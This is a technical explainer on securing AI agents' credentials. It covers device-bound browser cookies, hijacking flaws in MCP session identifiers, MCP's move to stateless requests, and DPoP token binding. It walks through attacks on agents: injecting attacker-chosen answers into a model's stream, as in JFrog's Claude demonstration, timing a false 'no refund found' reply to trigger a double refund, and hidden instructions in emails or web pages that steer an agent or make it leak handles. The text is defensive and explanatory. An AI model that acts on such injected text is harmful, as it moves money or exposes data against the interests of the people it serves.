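The thief has six minutes, longer than it took to export Cloudflare's support cases. If Anthropic noticed the theft at minute seven and refused to renew the session, the thief could still use the cookie for three more minutes. Corbado, which sells login software, therefore advises sites to cancel active cookies on the server as well.

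Access ends at minute ten only if the server keeps its own record of when cookie A expires and rejects it afterwards. The expiry date attached to a cookie is an instruction to the browser, and a thief's software can ignore it.

The thief could also use the six minutes to get new credentials or schedule tasks for the agent. In De Swardt's case, someone turned a session key into Claude Code tokens, and tokens like these would keep working after cookie A reached its ten-minute limit. A scheduled task could also run after that limit and email its results to an outside address. A site can prevent this by requiring a fresh signature from the device, or a new login, before it issues another credential or accepts a new scheduled task.

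### Malware that stays on the computer

The main objection to DBSC is that it doesn't stop malware from acting on the victim's own machine. Birgisson and Monsen concede that a browser cannot protect itself from malware running with the same privileges. Such malware can open a page in the logged-in browser and type a request to Claude. The hardware will sign the next challenge as usual, because the signature confirms only that the request comes from the right device, not who is giving the instructions.

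Malware can also send the thief each new cookie as the browser receives it. The Reddit user who posted Anthropic's email reported that the malware sent a batch of credentials to a remote server every few minutes. That report relied on Claude's analysis and may be inaccurate, but the method would work. A thief who received every ten-minute cookie promptly could stay in the account from another machine for as long as the malware kept running and the victim kept using the site. If malware already controls the browser when the user logs in, it can also register a key that the thief chose.

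Google replies that DBSC is meant to stop thieves from using sessions on other devices. Help Net Security's *To counter cookie theft, Chrome ships device-bound session credentials* (2026) describes how criminals bundle and sell stolen cookies, which works because cookies often last a long time. A ten-minute cookie would expire before most buyers had found it. The thief would need a running connection to each infected computer, which takes more effort and gives antivirus software more time to detect the malware. Removing the malware would also end the theft, whereas today a copied cookie can keep working after the infection is gone.

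The reply is convincing for the Claude campaign. If Anthropic is right that someone picked Claude sessions out of an older haul, DBSC would have made most of that haul useless. The reply is less convincing for a targeted attack on one employee, because an attacker already on that employee's computer may need only one request to search the company's mail, and can make it through the open browser.

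DBSC also does not protect credentials other than browser cookies. According to Anthropic's email, the malware copied credentials for other programs on the computer, and Okta found 24 working API keys for AI services in its sample. Even in Chrome, a computer without protected hardware gets no bound session. According to Report URI, the user logs in as normal and receives an ordinary cookie that a thief can use on any device.

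### When the agent's browser is in the cloud

Some agents use websites through a browser that runs on their provider's servers. If the refund agent checks a parcel on a courier's website this way, the cookie is sent from the provider's server rather than the shop employee's laptop.

An employee might log in to the courier's site on the laptop and copy the cookie to the agent's browser. This works unless the site uses DBSC, in which case the copying looks the same as a theft because a second machine is using a cookie bound to the first. The agent then loses access when the cookie expires. The employee would have to log in again inside the cloud browser, or the courier would have to offer a separate credential for the agent.

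After a login inside the cloud browser, the courier's site could bind the session to a key in the provider's hardware. This would stop a thief who copied the cookie from using it on another machine. But a signature from that key would show only that the request came from the provider's machine, not that the employee was present or had asked for anything. Cloud providers also move work between machines, and a key that cannot leave one machine would force a new login after each move. If the browser had no protected key storage, the session would fall back to an ordinary cookie.

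The provider could instead keep the keys in a central signing service that all its machines can use. The agent could then move between machines, but an intruder able to send requests to the service could renew many customers' sessions, much as the intruder in Drift's systems could reach many customers' tokens. The provider would need to check which customer and task each signing request belonged to.

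Malware on the employee's laptop could no longer find the courier's cookie there, but it could copy the employee's login to the agent provider and use that to control the cloud browser. In this arrangement, DBSC is therefore most useful on the provider's own website, because the employee still logs in to it from a device that can hold a key.

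## Session identifiers in the Model Context Protocol

Until July 2026, MCP servers, such as those behind Claude's connectors, could give each client a session identifier. The client is the part of an AI application that sends the model's tool calls. The identifier was never meant to prove who the client was, but between October 2025 and July 2026 researchers disclosed three flaws in which a server acted on an identifier without checking who had sent it.

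### How a session worked

The rules stood in the Model Context Protocol's *Transports* (2025). A session began with a handshake.

1. The client sent an "initialize" request with its name, the protocol version it wanted and the optional features it supported.
2. The server replied with its own version and features. It could add an identifier in a header called Mcp-Session-Id.
3. The client confirmed, and from then on sent the identifier with every request.
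4. The client could ask the server to delete the session when it had finished. The server could also end the session at any time, after which it answered "404 Not Found" and the client had to start again.

Vaswani (2026) points out in *Migrate Sessions to Stateless Requests with MCP 2026-07-28* that the session identifier was optional, although the handshake was compulsory. A server that kept no state between requests could omit the identifier.

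The server could answer a tool call with a single message or open a stream, a connection that stays open while the server sends several messages. The client could open another stream to receive updates it had not requested, such as a change in the list of tools. In the protocol's first version, from 2024, every answer came back on one long-lived stream. When the client opened that stream, the server sent back a web address containing the session identifier. The client sent its requests to that address, and the server used the identifier to find the stream for each answer.

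The server used the session identifier to find stored data, such as a half-filled shopping basket, and to choose where to send an answer. The identifier did not establish who was making the request. Servers that required an access token used the token for that. Servers that ran as a program on the user's computer had no session identifiers, because the application communicated with them directly.

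### The three flaws

The first flaw was in oatpp-mcp, which adds MCP to Oat++, a framework for writing web applications in C++. JFrog's *CVE-2025-6515 Prompt Hijacking Attack* (2025) traces it to the use of a session's memory address as its identifier. When a session ends, the program frees that memory, and a later session may get the same address and therefore the same identifier. An outsider could open and close many sessions, note their identifiers and wait for the server to give one of them to somebody else.

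If the outsider then sent a request under that identifier, the server put the response into the victim's stream. A client should ignore responses to requests it didn't send, and most clients match each response to a request by its ID number. But clients tend to number their requests upward from a low value, so an attacker can guess a valid ID.

JFrog, a software security company, demonstrated this with Claude and a test server that recommended Python packages. When the user asked for an image-processing package, Claude showed the one the attacker had chosen instead of the real answer. However, JFrog had set up the server for the demonstration. An attacker can't write arbitrary content into the stream because the server composes the answer, so they need a tool or a stored prompt whose output they can influence.

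The other two flaws were in the official Ruby SDK, a library for building MCP servers and clients. According to GitHub's *GHSA-QVQR-5CV7-WH35* (2026), the library stored one stream per session identifier. If a second client connected with the same identifier, its stream replaced the first client's and received all later tool results. The advisory states that the victim gets no indication of the hijacking, but in the advisory's demonstration the victim's program displays a disconnection message. The Python SDK did not have this flaw because it rejected a second stream for the same session.

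Four months later, a flaw emerged in how the Ruby library handled tool calls. Mondoo's *GHSA-5p9g-j988-pcwv* describes an attacker who sends a tool call with a stolen session identifier. The server runs the tool in the victim's session and sends the result to the victim. The March repair had protected the stream but not tool calls, so version 0.9.2, which contained that repair, is among the affected versions in OSV's *CVE-2026-67431* (2026).

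| Flaw | What the attacker needed | What the server did | Who got the answer | Severity out of 10 | Fixed in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CVE-2025-6515, oatpp-mcp | Network access to a server using the 2024 kind of stream | Gave a victim an identifier that the attacker had already seen | The victim | 6.8, medium | No fixed version listed |
| CVE-2026-33946, Ruby SDK | The victim's session identifier | Replaced the victim's stream with the attacker's | The attacker | 8.2, high | 0.9.2 |
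| CVE-2026-67431, Ruby SDK | The victim's session identifier | Ran the attacker's tool calls in the victim's session | The victim | 8.3, high | 0.23.0 |

The severity scores are a poor guide to which flaw was easiest to exploit. Only the flaw with the lowest score gave the attacker a session identifier. Both Ruby advisories assume that the attacker already has one, perhaps from a log or network traffic, and treat its theft as out of scope. The scores also come from different organisations. JFrog gave the 6.8 in *JFSA-2025-001494691* (2025), and GitHub gave the 8.2 shown in NVD's *CVE-2026-33946 Detail*. NVD, the US government database, had not yet added its own assessment. None of the advisories reports a real attack.

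### Reading, acting and misleading the model

The two Ruby flaws have almost equal scores but allow different kinds of harm. GitHub rated the March flaw as a high risk to confidentiality and no risk to integrity, meaning that an attacker could read data but not change it. The July flaw is rated as a high risk to integrity and no risk to confidentiality.

Suppose the refund agent has a session with its payment tool. With the March flaw, a thief who had the session identifier could read the results of the agent's calls, including customers' names and the amounts paid. With the July flaw, the thief could order a refund, and the server would carry it out in the agent's session. The confirmation would go to the agent, but the thief would still receive the money. GitLab's *CVE-2026-67431* (2026) calls this a silent attack because the victim has little chance of noticing that someone else is using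 the session.

The misdirected answer can also do harm, because the agent's model reads it. The agent might ask whether order 1182 has already been refunded. An attacker who can put answers into the agent's stream could ask the payment tool about an order that has had no refund, and time it so that the reply "no refund found" reaches the agent first. The agent would then refund order 1182 a second time. Because the reply came from the real server and correctly answered the attacker's question, the agent could check the server's identity or a signature on the reply and find nothing wrong, unless the signature also covered the question.

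The oatpp-mcp flaw made this possible, as did the July flaw in the Ruby SDK, which let an attacker use a single request both to act in the victim's session and to mislead the victim's model. The Model Context Protocol's older security guidance treats these harms as two separate attacks, impersonation and prompt injection (slipping instructions into text that a model reads). It describes a version of prompt injection against services that run on several machines, which may share a message queue sorted by session identifier. The attacker sends a message to one machine under the victim's identifier, and another machine collects it from the queue and delivers it to the victim. An attacker might also trigger a change in the server's list of tools, leaving the victim's agent with tools its owner did not know were switched on.

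### Repairing a server that uses sessions

JFrog recommends identifiers with at least 128 bits of randomness. An attacker who tried a billion identifiers a second would need about 5 × 10²¹ years, on average, to find a particular one. That much randomness fixes the flaw in oatpp-mcp, where the attacker relied on identifiers being reused. It would not have helped the Ruby SDK, which already gave every session a fresh UUID (a standard long identifier), because the attacker there had a copy of the identifier.

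To stop an attacker from using a copied session identifier, the server has to check on every request that the session belongs to the user making it. MCP's guidance suggests storing each session under a key made of the user's ID followed by the session identifier. The server takes the user's ID from the access token, so the client cannot choose it. Suppose Alice's session is stored as "alice:7f3c". If Mallory sends the identifier 7f3c with Mallory's own token, the server looks for "mallory:7f3c" and finds nothing.

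Of the ten official SDKs, only those for C# and Go tied sessions to users when GitHub published the March advisory. Most of the others, including the Python SDK, checked only that the identifier existed, although the Python SDK does refuse duplicate streams. *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the Python SDK's session manager finds a session by its identifier alone, so anyone with an account on the server could use a leaked identifier.

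An ownership check works only if the server can tell users apart. If every agent in a company connects through one shared account, they all have the same user ID, and any of them can use another's session. A thief who has copied a user's access token as well as the session identifier also passes the check.

MCP's guidance only recommends the ownership check, but it forbids servers to use sessions for authentication. A server that requires a login must verify every request. A developer used to login cookies could easily assume that an MCP session identifier works the same way, since the client also receives it at the start and sends it back with each request.

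Sessions should also expire. Before version 0.23.0, the Ruby SDK by default kept a session until the client asked to delete it, so a stolen identifier had no time limit. GitLab lists this as a separate flaw because an attacker could open sessions until the server ran out of memory. JFrog recommends that clients use unpredictable request numbers and reject any answer that does not match a request. That would make it much harder for an attacker to pass the model a false answer, but the server would still run the attacker's tool call.

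### Why MCP dropped sessions

On 28 July 2026, MCP's maintainers released a version of the protocol without a handshake or session identifiers. Each request now carries the protocol version and the client's features. The maintainers cited reliability and scaling as the reasons for the change (Model Context Protocol, 2026), and the two proposals behind it have little to do with theft.

Hefner and Roth (2025), in *Make MCP Stateless*, start from how companies run large services, with many copies of a server behind a load balancer that distributes incoming requests. If one copy holds a client's session in its memory, the load balancer has to keep sending that client to the same copy, and the session is lost if that copy crashes. Developers also have to write code that clears away old sessions, and mistakes in it cause memory leaks.

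Alexander objects that nobody had defined how long a session should last. ChatGPT opened a new one for every tool call, and Claude's website did the same until recently. Most desktop applications opened one at launch and kept it until the user quit, while web applications usually opened one each time a page loaded. A shop that kept a customer's basket in the session would lose it between two calls from ChatGPT. With a desktop application, it would put the items from every open conversation into one basket, even with no attacker involved. The Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that now hosts MCP, describes the same hazard, in which instructions from one conversation influence another.

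Sessions also made it harder to cache tool lists. A server could offer different tools in different sessions, so a client had to fetch the list for each new session, even though most servers never change it. If an agent starts 20 helper agents that each use the same 10 servers, the helpers make 200 requests for tool lists. Without sessions, the first agent can fetch the 10 lists once and share them. Making sessions optional would not have solved this, because a client can't tell in advance which servers vary their lists.

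The dates also suggest that security was not the main motive. Hefner and Roth's proposal is from June 2025, four months before JFrog published the first of the three flaws. Its security section is mainly a warning that, with no handshake, servers must authenticate every request independently. Alexander discusses hijacking, but mostly to argue that the replacement for sessions brings no new kind of vulnerability.

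Still, the change removes what made these attacks work. Each response now returns on the connection that carried the request, so an attacker who sends a request receives the response and has no session identifier to send it to someone else. Notifications about changed tools travel on a stream that the client opens with its own request. The redesign created other problems. A client whose connection breaks loses the response and has to send the request again, and a server that pauses to ask the user something can now leave its saved state with the client.

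### Baskets, browsers and other state handles

Servers still need to remember things between calls, and they now use state handles to do so. In Alexander's example, the model calls a tool named create_basket and gets back the handle "bsk_a1b2c3". It then calls add_item with that handle and a product code to add shoes, and checkout with the same handle to pay. Many servers already worked this way. GitHub's server returns a number when an agent creates a pull request (a proposed code change), and the agent uses that number to update or merge the pull request.

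Handles can do some things that sessions could not. For example, several helper agents shopping for one order need to share a basket, but each needs its own web browser. Sharing a session would make them interfere with each other's browsing, while separate sessions would give them separate baskets. With handles, the main agent gives them all the same basket handle, and each opens its own browser. Handles also survive when a user closes a conversation and reopens it on another device, because they are part of the transcript.

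The model might lose the handle or copy it wrongly. Alexander replies that models already carry file paths and web addresses through long conversations reliably, but cites no measurements. The risk is greater when the application shortens a long conversation by summarising its earlier parts, because the summary may leave out the handle. Alexander concedes this but points out that a model with a session would also lose track of what was in its basket. A tool that lists the user's open baskets would let the model recover the handle. Such a tool has to identify the user making the request, and the new version of MCP dropped a standard request for listing long-running tasks because, according to the Model Context Protocol project, it could not be limited safely without sessions.

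A copying mistake can also be a security problem. If a shop numbers its baskets 1041, 1042 and 1043, one wrong digit can put an item in a stranger's basket. If the shop uses long random handles instead, a miscopied handle will almost certainly match no basket and produce an error.

### What someone with a copied handle can do

Session identifiers were sent in a header outside the model's input, but handles appear in the conversation. They therefore also end up in chat logs, in the instructions one agent gives another, and in text that users copy and paste. Anything that can make a model repeat its conversation, such as hidden instructions on a web page, can also expose them.

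Alexander proposes that the server check the handle together with the login on every call, so that having the handle is not enough to gain access. Google does this with private documents. Many people may see a document's address, in a browser's history for example, but only those with permission can open it. If the shop does the same, Mallory cannot access Alice's basket even after reading "bsk_a1b2c3" in a leaked chat log.

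On a server with no login, the handle is a bearer credential. For these servers, Alexander recommends at least 128 bits from a secure random source and a limited lifetime, the usual practice for password-reset links. Twenty-two characters are enough if each is chosen at random from 64 possibilities. The handle in the basket example would be far too short. If its last six characters are hexadecimal digits, there are about 16.8 million possibilities, and a program making a thousand guesses a second would try them all in under five hours. A short handle would matter less on a server that checks the owner. Length doesn't prevent copying, so without that check, anyone who finds a 128-bit handle in a log can use it until it expires.

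Alexander's proposal requires neither recommendation, and the protocol could not enforce them because nothing distinguishes a handle from any other text. MCP's security guidance bans treating a handle as authentication, but that also depends on each developer following it. This is a disadvantage compared with sessions, because a library could check a session's owner for every server built with it, as the C# and Go libraries did, and the Ruby SDK's developers could fix a missing check with one release. Handles don't allow this, since a library can't identify "basket_id" as something that needs an owner. If a shop's developer forgets the check in one tool out of twelve, an attacker with a copied handle can use that tool, and only the shop can fix it.

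### Servers that still use sessions

The new version of the protocol removed sessions without a transition period, but a server that depends on them can stay on an earlier version indefinitely, and clients can support both. The Python client tries the new protocol first and falls back to the old handshake (Model Context Protocol, *Protocol versions*). The TypeScript client still uses the old handshake by default (Model Context Protocol, *Supporting protocol revision 2026-07-28*). The Ruby SDK supports the new version and four older ones (Model Context Protocol, *Protocol Versions*).

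Alexander used a language model to classify a random sample of 1,000 open-source MCP servers. In 90% of them, the server's own code never referred to the session identifier. Another 6.3% contained only routine set-up code. The remaining 3.7% used the identifier, mostly to store data, and a few of these (0.5% of the sample) tied login information to it.

The survey is good evidence that most developers can move to the new protocol with little rewriting, but weaker evidence about exposure to the three flaws. A library can issue and check session identifiers without them appearing in the server's own code, so a server among the 90% could still have had the Ruby flaws. Many other servers in the 90% may run only on a user's own computer and never have had identifiers. The survey also counted code rather than servers in use.

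The main SDKs get nearly half a billion downloads a month, but the same SDK can serve both old and new clients, so download counts don't show which version of the protocol is in use either. On the day of the release, Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) said that support was still rolling out across Anthropic's products and that Claude's directory had more than 950 servers. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes*, the 2024 kind of stream, which the oatpp-mcp attack depended on, will remain part of the protocol until at least July 2027. Anyone running an older Ruby server needs version 0.23.0 or later, since 0.9.2 fixes only the first of the library's two hijacking flaws.

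## Access tokens that work only with a private key

MCP no longer has sessions, so a server that requires a login has to identify each client by its access token, normally a bearer credential. The main standard for binding such a token to a private key is Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published as RFC 9449 in 2023. DPoP resembles Chrome's device-bound cookies, but a DPoP client signs every request, while Chrome signs only when it renews a cookie.

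### How DPoP binds a token to a key

*OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) describes the process, which would work as follows for the refund agent and its payment tool.

1. The agent's software creates a key pair and keeps the private key to itself.
2. It asks the authorization server for an access token. With the request it sends a proof, a short signed message that contains the public key.
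3. The authorization server checks the proof and issues a token that carries a fingerprint of the public key. The fingerprint is a SHA-256 hash, and nobody can feasibly find a second key that produces the same one.
4. For every request to the payment tool's server, the agent sends the token together with a new proof.

The table below shows what the decoded proof for the $80 refund might look like, with the key and hash shortened and the "https" prefix left off the address.

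| Field | Value | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| typ | dpop+jwt | The message is a DPoP proof |
| alg | ES256 | The signature algorithm |
| jwk | P-256 key, x = l8tF…, y = 9VE4… | The agent's public key |
| jti | Vd3kQ9xT-7mLw2Za | A random identifier for this proof |
| htm | POST | The HTTP method of the request |
| htu | pay.example/mcp | The address of the request |
| iat | 1796466600 | The time of signing, 10:30 UTC on 5 December 2026 |
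| ath | fUHy… | A hash of the access token |

The agent signs all of this with its private key. The token hash matters when one agent uses the same key for several people's tokens. Without the hash, someone who captured a proof sent with Alice's token could attach it to Bob's token.

### What the server checks

The payment server checks that the access token itself is valid, as it would for any token. Fett and colleagues then require twelve checks on the proof, in any order:

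1. The request has no more than one DPoP header.
2. The header contains a single, well-formed signed message.
3. The message has all the required fields.
4. Its type is "dpop+jwt", so a thief cannot substitute something the agent signed for another purpose.
5. The algorithm is a public-key signature that the server accepts.
6. The signature matches the public key in the proof.
7. The client has not included its private key by mistake.
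8. The method in the proof matches the request.
9. The address matches too, ignoring anything after a question mark.
10. If the server has given the client a nonce, the proof contains it.
11. The client made the proof recently, usually within seconds or minutes.
12. The token hash matches the token, and the fingerprint in the token matches the public key in the proof.

A thief who has copied only the token can create a new key pair and sign a proof that passes the first eleven checks, but the proof fails the twelfth because the new key has a different fingerprint.

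None of the twelve checks requires the server to remember which proofs it has already accepted. Fett and colleagues leave that to the operator.

### Four thefts

Suppose the agent's token lasts from 10:00 to 11:00, the payment server accepts a proof for 60 seconds, and a thief strikes at 10:30.

| What the thief gets | What the thief can do | For how long |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The token | Nothing, if the server enforces DPoP | No time at all |
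| The token and one proof | Send requests with the same method to the same address | At most 60 seconds |
| The token and the private key | Anything the token allows, from any computer | Until 11:00, or longer if the thief can renew the token |
| Control of the running agent | Anything the token allows, with the agent's own signature | As long as the control lasts, and possibly afterwards |

The first theft can still succeed at a server that doesn't support DPoP. Such a server would probably treat the token as an ordinary bearer token, because under the standards it should ignore fields it doesn't recognise. This lets companies introduce DPoP gradually, but the token remains a bearer credential at every server they have not upgraded. A server that supports both bearer and DPoP-bound tokens must reject a bound token that arrives without a proof.

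A thief could find a token and a proof together in a log that records full request headers, but the proof has usually expired by the time anyone reads the log, so the thief would have to watch the traffic live. If the server keeps a record of used proofs, the thief also has to use the proof before the agent does. Someone who controls a proxy could hold back the agent's request and use its proof for a different request, and the agent would then get a duplicate-proof error.

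A thief who has the private key can sign as many proofs as the agent can. Whether the thief still has access after 11:00 depends on the refresh token. If the agent has no login of its own at the authorization server, the server binds the refresh token to the same key, so a thief who has both can still get new access tokens. An agent with its own login must present that login along with the refresh token.

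The protection therefore depends largely on where the agent keeps its key. In the Drift theft, the intruder copied secrets out of environment variables. If Drift had used DPoP but stored the private key there, the intruder would have taken the key along with the tokens. DPoP would have protected Drift's customers only if the key had been in hardware or a signing service that never releases it. Even then, it would have prevented only use of the tokens from outside Drift's systems.

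An attacker who controls the running agent can use the key without copying it, just as malware on a victim's computer can use a device-bound cookie there. The attacker can also have the agent sign proofs with future timestamps, such as 10:45 and 10:46, and use them after losing control of the agent. Fett and colleagues give the example of a bank employee who makes proofs on a bank computer and later uses them on another machine, outside the bank's audit controls. These proofs stop working when the token expires, because each proof contains the token's hash and nobody can compute the hash of a token that doesn't exist yet. An attacker may also be able to start a new authorization from inside the client and bind the resulting token to their own key, which lets them use it even when the client is offline.

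### Remembering used proofs

A server that rejects repeated proofs must store the identifiers it has seen. If it receives r requests a second and accepts each proof for W seconds, it stores N = r × W entries. At 200 requests a second and a 60-second window, that is 12,000 entries. If each entry is a 32-byte hash and an 8-byte expiry time, they take up 480 kilobytes, which is trivial for a modern server.

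If the server also accepts proofs dated up to ten seconds in the future, to allow for clients whose clocks run fast, it may have to keep each entry for 70 seconds, and the store grows to 14,000 entries. With a one-day window, it would hold about 17 million. Fett and colleagues warn that an attacker could try to fill the server's memory with very long identifiers, so the server should refuse them or store only their hashes. It should also verify the signature before storing anything, or strangers could fill the store with junk.

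Sharing the store is harder than finding space for it. If the payment tool runs as four copies behind a load balancer, each with its own store, an attacker who sends the same proof to all four gets it accepted four times. The copies need a common store, and they must check for an identifier and record it in a single step. Otherwise, two copies handling requests at the same moment could both find the identifier missing. If the store goes down, the operator must either reject every request or risk replays.

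Requiring servers to share a store of used proofs partly undoes the benefit of removing sessions from MCP. Fett and colleagues acknowledge that strict single use of each proof may not be feasible when the servers share no state. In *Auditable Session Admission for Cross-Silo Federated Learning*, Fenoglio and Treleaven (2026) built a gateway that uses proofs modelled on DPoP, for organisations that train a model together. They made the store of used proofs optional and checked each request from its contents alone. Their gateway can detect a thief who has only a stolen token, but without the store, a complete copied request could pass again while its timestamp is still fresh.

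A server can also require each proof to include a nonce that the server chose. It rejects the agent's first request and returns an unpredictable nonce, which the agent includes in the proof when it tries again. The server can send later nonces with successful responses, which saves the extra round trip. An attacker who controls the agent at 10:30 cannot know the nonce for 10:45, so proofs made in advance for that time will fail. If the server puts its own time in the nonce, it no longer has to trust the agent's clock.

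Clients may use the same DPoP nonce in many proofs, so it is not quite a nonce in the usual sense. It limits a proof's age but does not make the proof single-use. The server therefore still needs the store to catch a copy sent a few seconds later.

Neither measure stops a legitimate agent from accidentally issuing the same refund twice. When a reply is lost, Fett and colleagues recommend signing a new proof for the retry. The new proof has a new identifier, so the payment server accepts it and pays again, unless the request also carries an idempotency key. If the agent resends the old proof instead, the server rejects it, but the rejection doesn't show whether the first refund went through.

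### The amount is not in the signature

A DPoP proof covers the method and address of a request but not its body, which contains the refund amount. If an attacker changes "$80" to "$800" and nothing else, the proof still passes all twelve checks.

This matters more for MCP than for many other services. A conventional payment service might have one address for looking up a refund and another for sending one, so a proof for the first would fail at the second. An MCP server normally receives every tool call at a single address and reads the tool's name from the request body. A proof that the agent signed to look up order 1182 would therefore also work for a request to refund it.

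Fett and colleagues left the request body out of DPoP to keep it simple, and rely on TLS, the encryption behind HTTPS, to protect it. TLS protects the request across the internet, but many companies decrypt traffic at a load balancer or security gateway before passing it on inside their own network. A compromised gateway there could alter the body.

One remedy is to add a hash of the body to the proof, which the standard permits. Fenoglio and Treleaven did this, first putting the body into a consistent format so that changes in spacing or field order would not change the hash.

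HTTP Message Signatures (RFC 9421) are more general because the sender chooses which parts of a request to sign. To cover the refund amount, the agent computes a hash of the body, puts it in a header called Content-Digest, and signs that header together with the method, the address and the token. The payment server recomputes the hash from the body it received and checks the signature. It must also check that the signature covers the digest, since an attacker could otherwise change both the body and the digest. The drawbacks are that each service has to decide what clients must sign, and that a gateway that rewrites a signed part will break the signature. As with DPoP, the server will still accept an exact copy of a request unless it checks the request's age and keeps a record of the requests it has accepted.

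With mutual TLS, the client does not have to sign each request separately. In ordinary TLS only the server proves its identity when a connection opens, but in mutual TLS the client also presents a certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key. Under RFC 8705, the authorization server puts the certificate's fingerprint in the access token, and the payment server compares it with the client's certificate on the connection. A thief who copies a request from a log cannot replay it over a new connection without the private key. Because TLS also protects the request body in transit, Fett and colleagues accept that TLS-based methods can protect against replay and tampering better than DPoP.

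The drawback is that the connection may end at the load balancer, which then has to pass the certificate's details to the payment server, usually in a header. The operator has to make sure that no outsider can write that header. Somebody also has to issue and renew the certificates, which is manageable for a company's own agents but awkward for an application that thousands of strangers install.

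### Tokens for one server only

A token can also name the server it is for. Under RFC 8707, the agent states which server it wants to use when it asks for a token. The authorization server writes that name into the token as its audience, and every other server should reject the token.

This restriction stops a dishonest database service from using the agent's token at the payment tool. It does not stop a thief who uses the token at the service it was issued for, as the Drift thieves did with Salesforce tokens.

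Fett and colleagues argue that audience restriction, which limits a token to a named server, has proved too cumbersome for many deployments, and that binding tokens to a key is simpler and more robust. DPoP stops a dishonest server from using a client's token elsewhere, because that server cannot sign a proof for another address. MCP's developers nevertheless started with audience restriction. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) requires clients to name the server in every token request, even if the authorization server ignores the name, and requires MCP servers to accept only tokens issued for them. The two methods stop different thefts, so a payment tool would do well to use both.

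### Tokens made for an agent's task

Even when the refund agent signs its request, the payment server may not be able to tell who asked for the refund or whether a helper agent has exceeded its instructions. Several proposals aim to put that information in the token.

*HDP* (Dalugoda, 2026) proposes Human Delegation Provenance tokens. A token for a refund would name the employee who approved it, state the purpose and list the permitted tools. Each agent that passes the task on adds a signed entry, and each signature covers all the earlier entries, so nobody can remove or alter one undetected. The receiver checks the token's version, expiry date, original signature and session, as well as the number, order and signatures of the entries. Tokens last 24 hours by default.

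Dalugoda argues that a stolen token is useful only within its original session, because the token contains a session identifier. Whether this is true depends on how the payment server identifies the current session. The token is signed but not encrypted, so a thief who copies it can read the identifier. If the server takes the current session from a request header, the thief can put the identifier there and pass the check. If the server takes it from a connection that the agent opened with a private key, the thief fails, but the key would have kept the thief out even without the session identifier in the token.

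A session field still helps limit what a credential can be used for. For example, an agent that mistakenly presents yesterday's token in today's workflow gets an error. In Fenoglio and Treleaven's design, the client signs the session identifier as part of each proof, so someone without the key cannot move a captured request to another session.

The 24-hour lifetime is a bigger weakness. The receiver needs only the issuer's public key, the session identifier and the time to check a token, so it can work offline. But it therefore cannot detect whether the token has been used before or whether the employee has withdrawn approval. A thief inside the session could present the token repeatedly all day. Dalugoda recommends lifetimes of minutes for sensitive work, which would have been a better default for payments.

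The first version also uses the issuer's key for every signature, including those on the agents' entries. Agents must therefore either hold that key, which would let a compromised agent forge an employee's authorization, or ask the issuer to sign each entry. Dalugoda plans separate keys for the next version.

Subramanian and Sengupta (2026), in *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents*, focus more on helper agents. In their example, a traveller gives a coordinating agent $5,000 to plan a trip to Paris. The coordinator gives a flight agent a token that lets it hold seats costing up to $1,500, but not buy them. Once the traveller approves the plan, the coordinator revokes that token and issues another that permits the purchase. Each token names the agent that may use it, and the airline can ask that agent to sign a random challenge. The airline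 also checks that every grant in the chain is narrower than the one before.

That check cannot enforce the total budget. If the coordinator gives four helpers $1,500 each, each grant is under $5,000, but together they come to $6,000. The airline sees only the flight agent's chain, and the hotel sees only the hotel agent's. Keeping total spending under $5,000 requires a running total that all the sellers check, much as catching a reused proof requires a store that all copies of a server share.

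Revocation needs something similar. If the airline can verify a token entirely offline, the traveller has no reliable way to cancel it. Subramanian and Sengupta propose that the airline ask an online service whether the token is still valid, and consider the delay acceptable in most cases. They are surely right about payments, which need a network connection anyway.

Two sets of IETF drafts deal with programs inside a company's own systems. In the transaction tokens draft, the first service to receive a request obtains a short-lived signed token that records who made the request and what it is for. The other internal services pass the token along and can check that nobody has changed those details. A copied token works inside the company until it expires, unless the services also require the sender to prove that it holds a private key.

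Under the workload-identity drafts from the WIMSE working group, each running program gets a short-lived credential containing its public key. The program uses mutual TLS or signs its requests to prove that it holds the matching private key. A refund service could use this credential to identify the program and a second one to identify the refund. Short lifetimes will help less if the company keeps issuing fresh tokens for an old approval.

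### When the agent signs a harmful request

None of these methods blocks a harmful request from an agent that has obeyed a hidden instruction in a customer's email, because the agent's own software will sign a valid proof for the request. Fett and colleagues say that DPoP's security is no longer guaranteed once an attacker can run code in the client. If the client uses a language model, the attacker may not need to run code, because text can be enough to change what the agent requests.

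Dalugoda's tokens would leave better evidence for an audit, because an action with no matching entry in the chain would stand out. But a manipulated agent can add a genuine entry with a misleading description, and Dalugoda concedes that the protocol cannot detect this.

A partial answer is to move the keys into a separate signing service with its own rules. Subramanian and Sengupta propose a "credential wallet" that runs as its own process, where the model cannot read it. The agent requests a signature, and the wallet grants or refuses the request under its rules. Subramanian and Sengupta recommend that every refusal look the same, so that an attacker cannot discover the rules by trial and error.

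For the refund, the wallet could look up the employee's approval and refuse any amount but $80, any customer but the one named, and any second payment. It would have to get these facts from the shop's own records, because an attacker who had manipulated the model could also control its description of the approval.

The wallet also has to inspect the request it is signing, and DPoP's unsigned body is again a problem, because a standard proof requires only the method, the address and the token. If the wallet returns the proof to the agent, the agent can attach it to a request for $800. The wallet should therefore either send the request itself, as Kenney and colleagues' vault does, or also sign a hash of the body.

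Even a well-designed wallet can enforce only the rules it has been given. If a rule permits refunds of up to $80 without approval, an attacker who controls the agent can repeatedly request them for customers who are owed nothing. The wallet still limits the damage because it blocks requests outside its rules, whereas a thief with a bearer token could make any request the token allowed.

### Support in late 2026

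DPoP is used outside agent workflows. The social network Bluesky requires it, according to WorkOS's *DPoP (RFC 9449) explained* (2026). go-oidc-provider's *Sender constraint* explains that FAPI 2.0, a set of security rules for banking and other sensitive services, requires either DPoP or mutual TLS.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) does not yet include DPoP. In the July 2026 version, a client that uses the protocol's authorization rules must send its token in a header marked "Bearer", and the list of standards behind those rules omits DPoP. Authorization remains optional. The project's official list of authorization extensions has no entry for DPoP either. Its two entries are for programs that log in without a user and for companies that manage access centrally.

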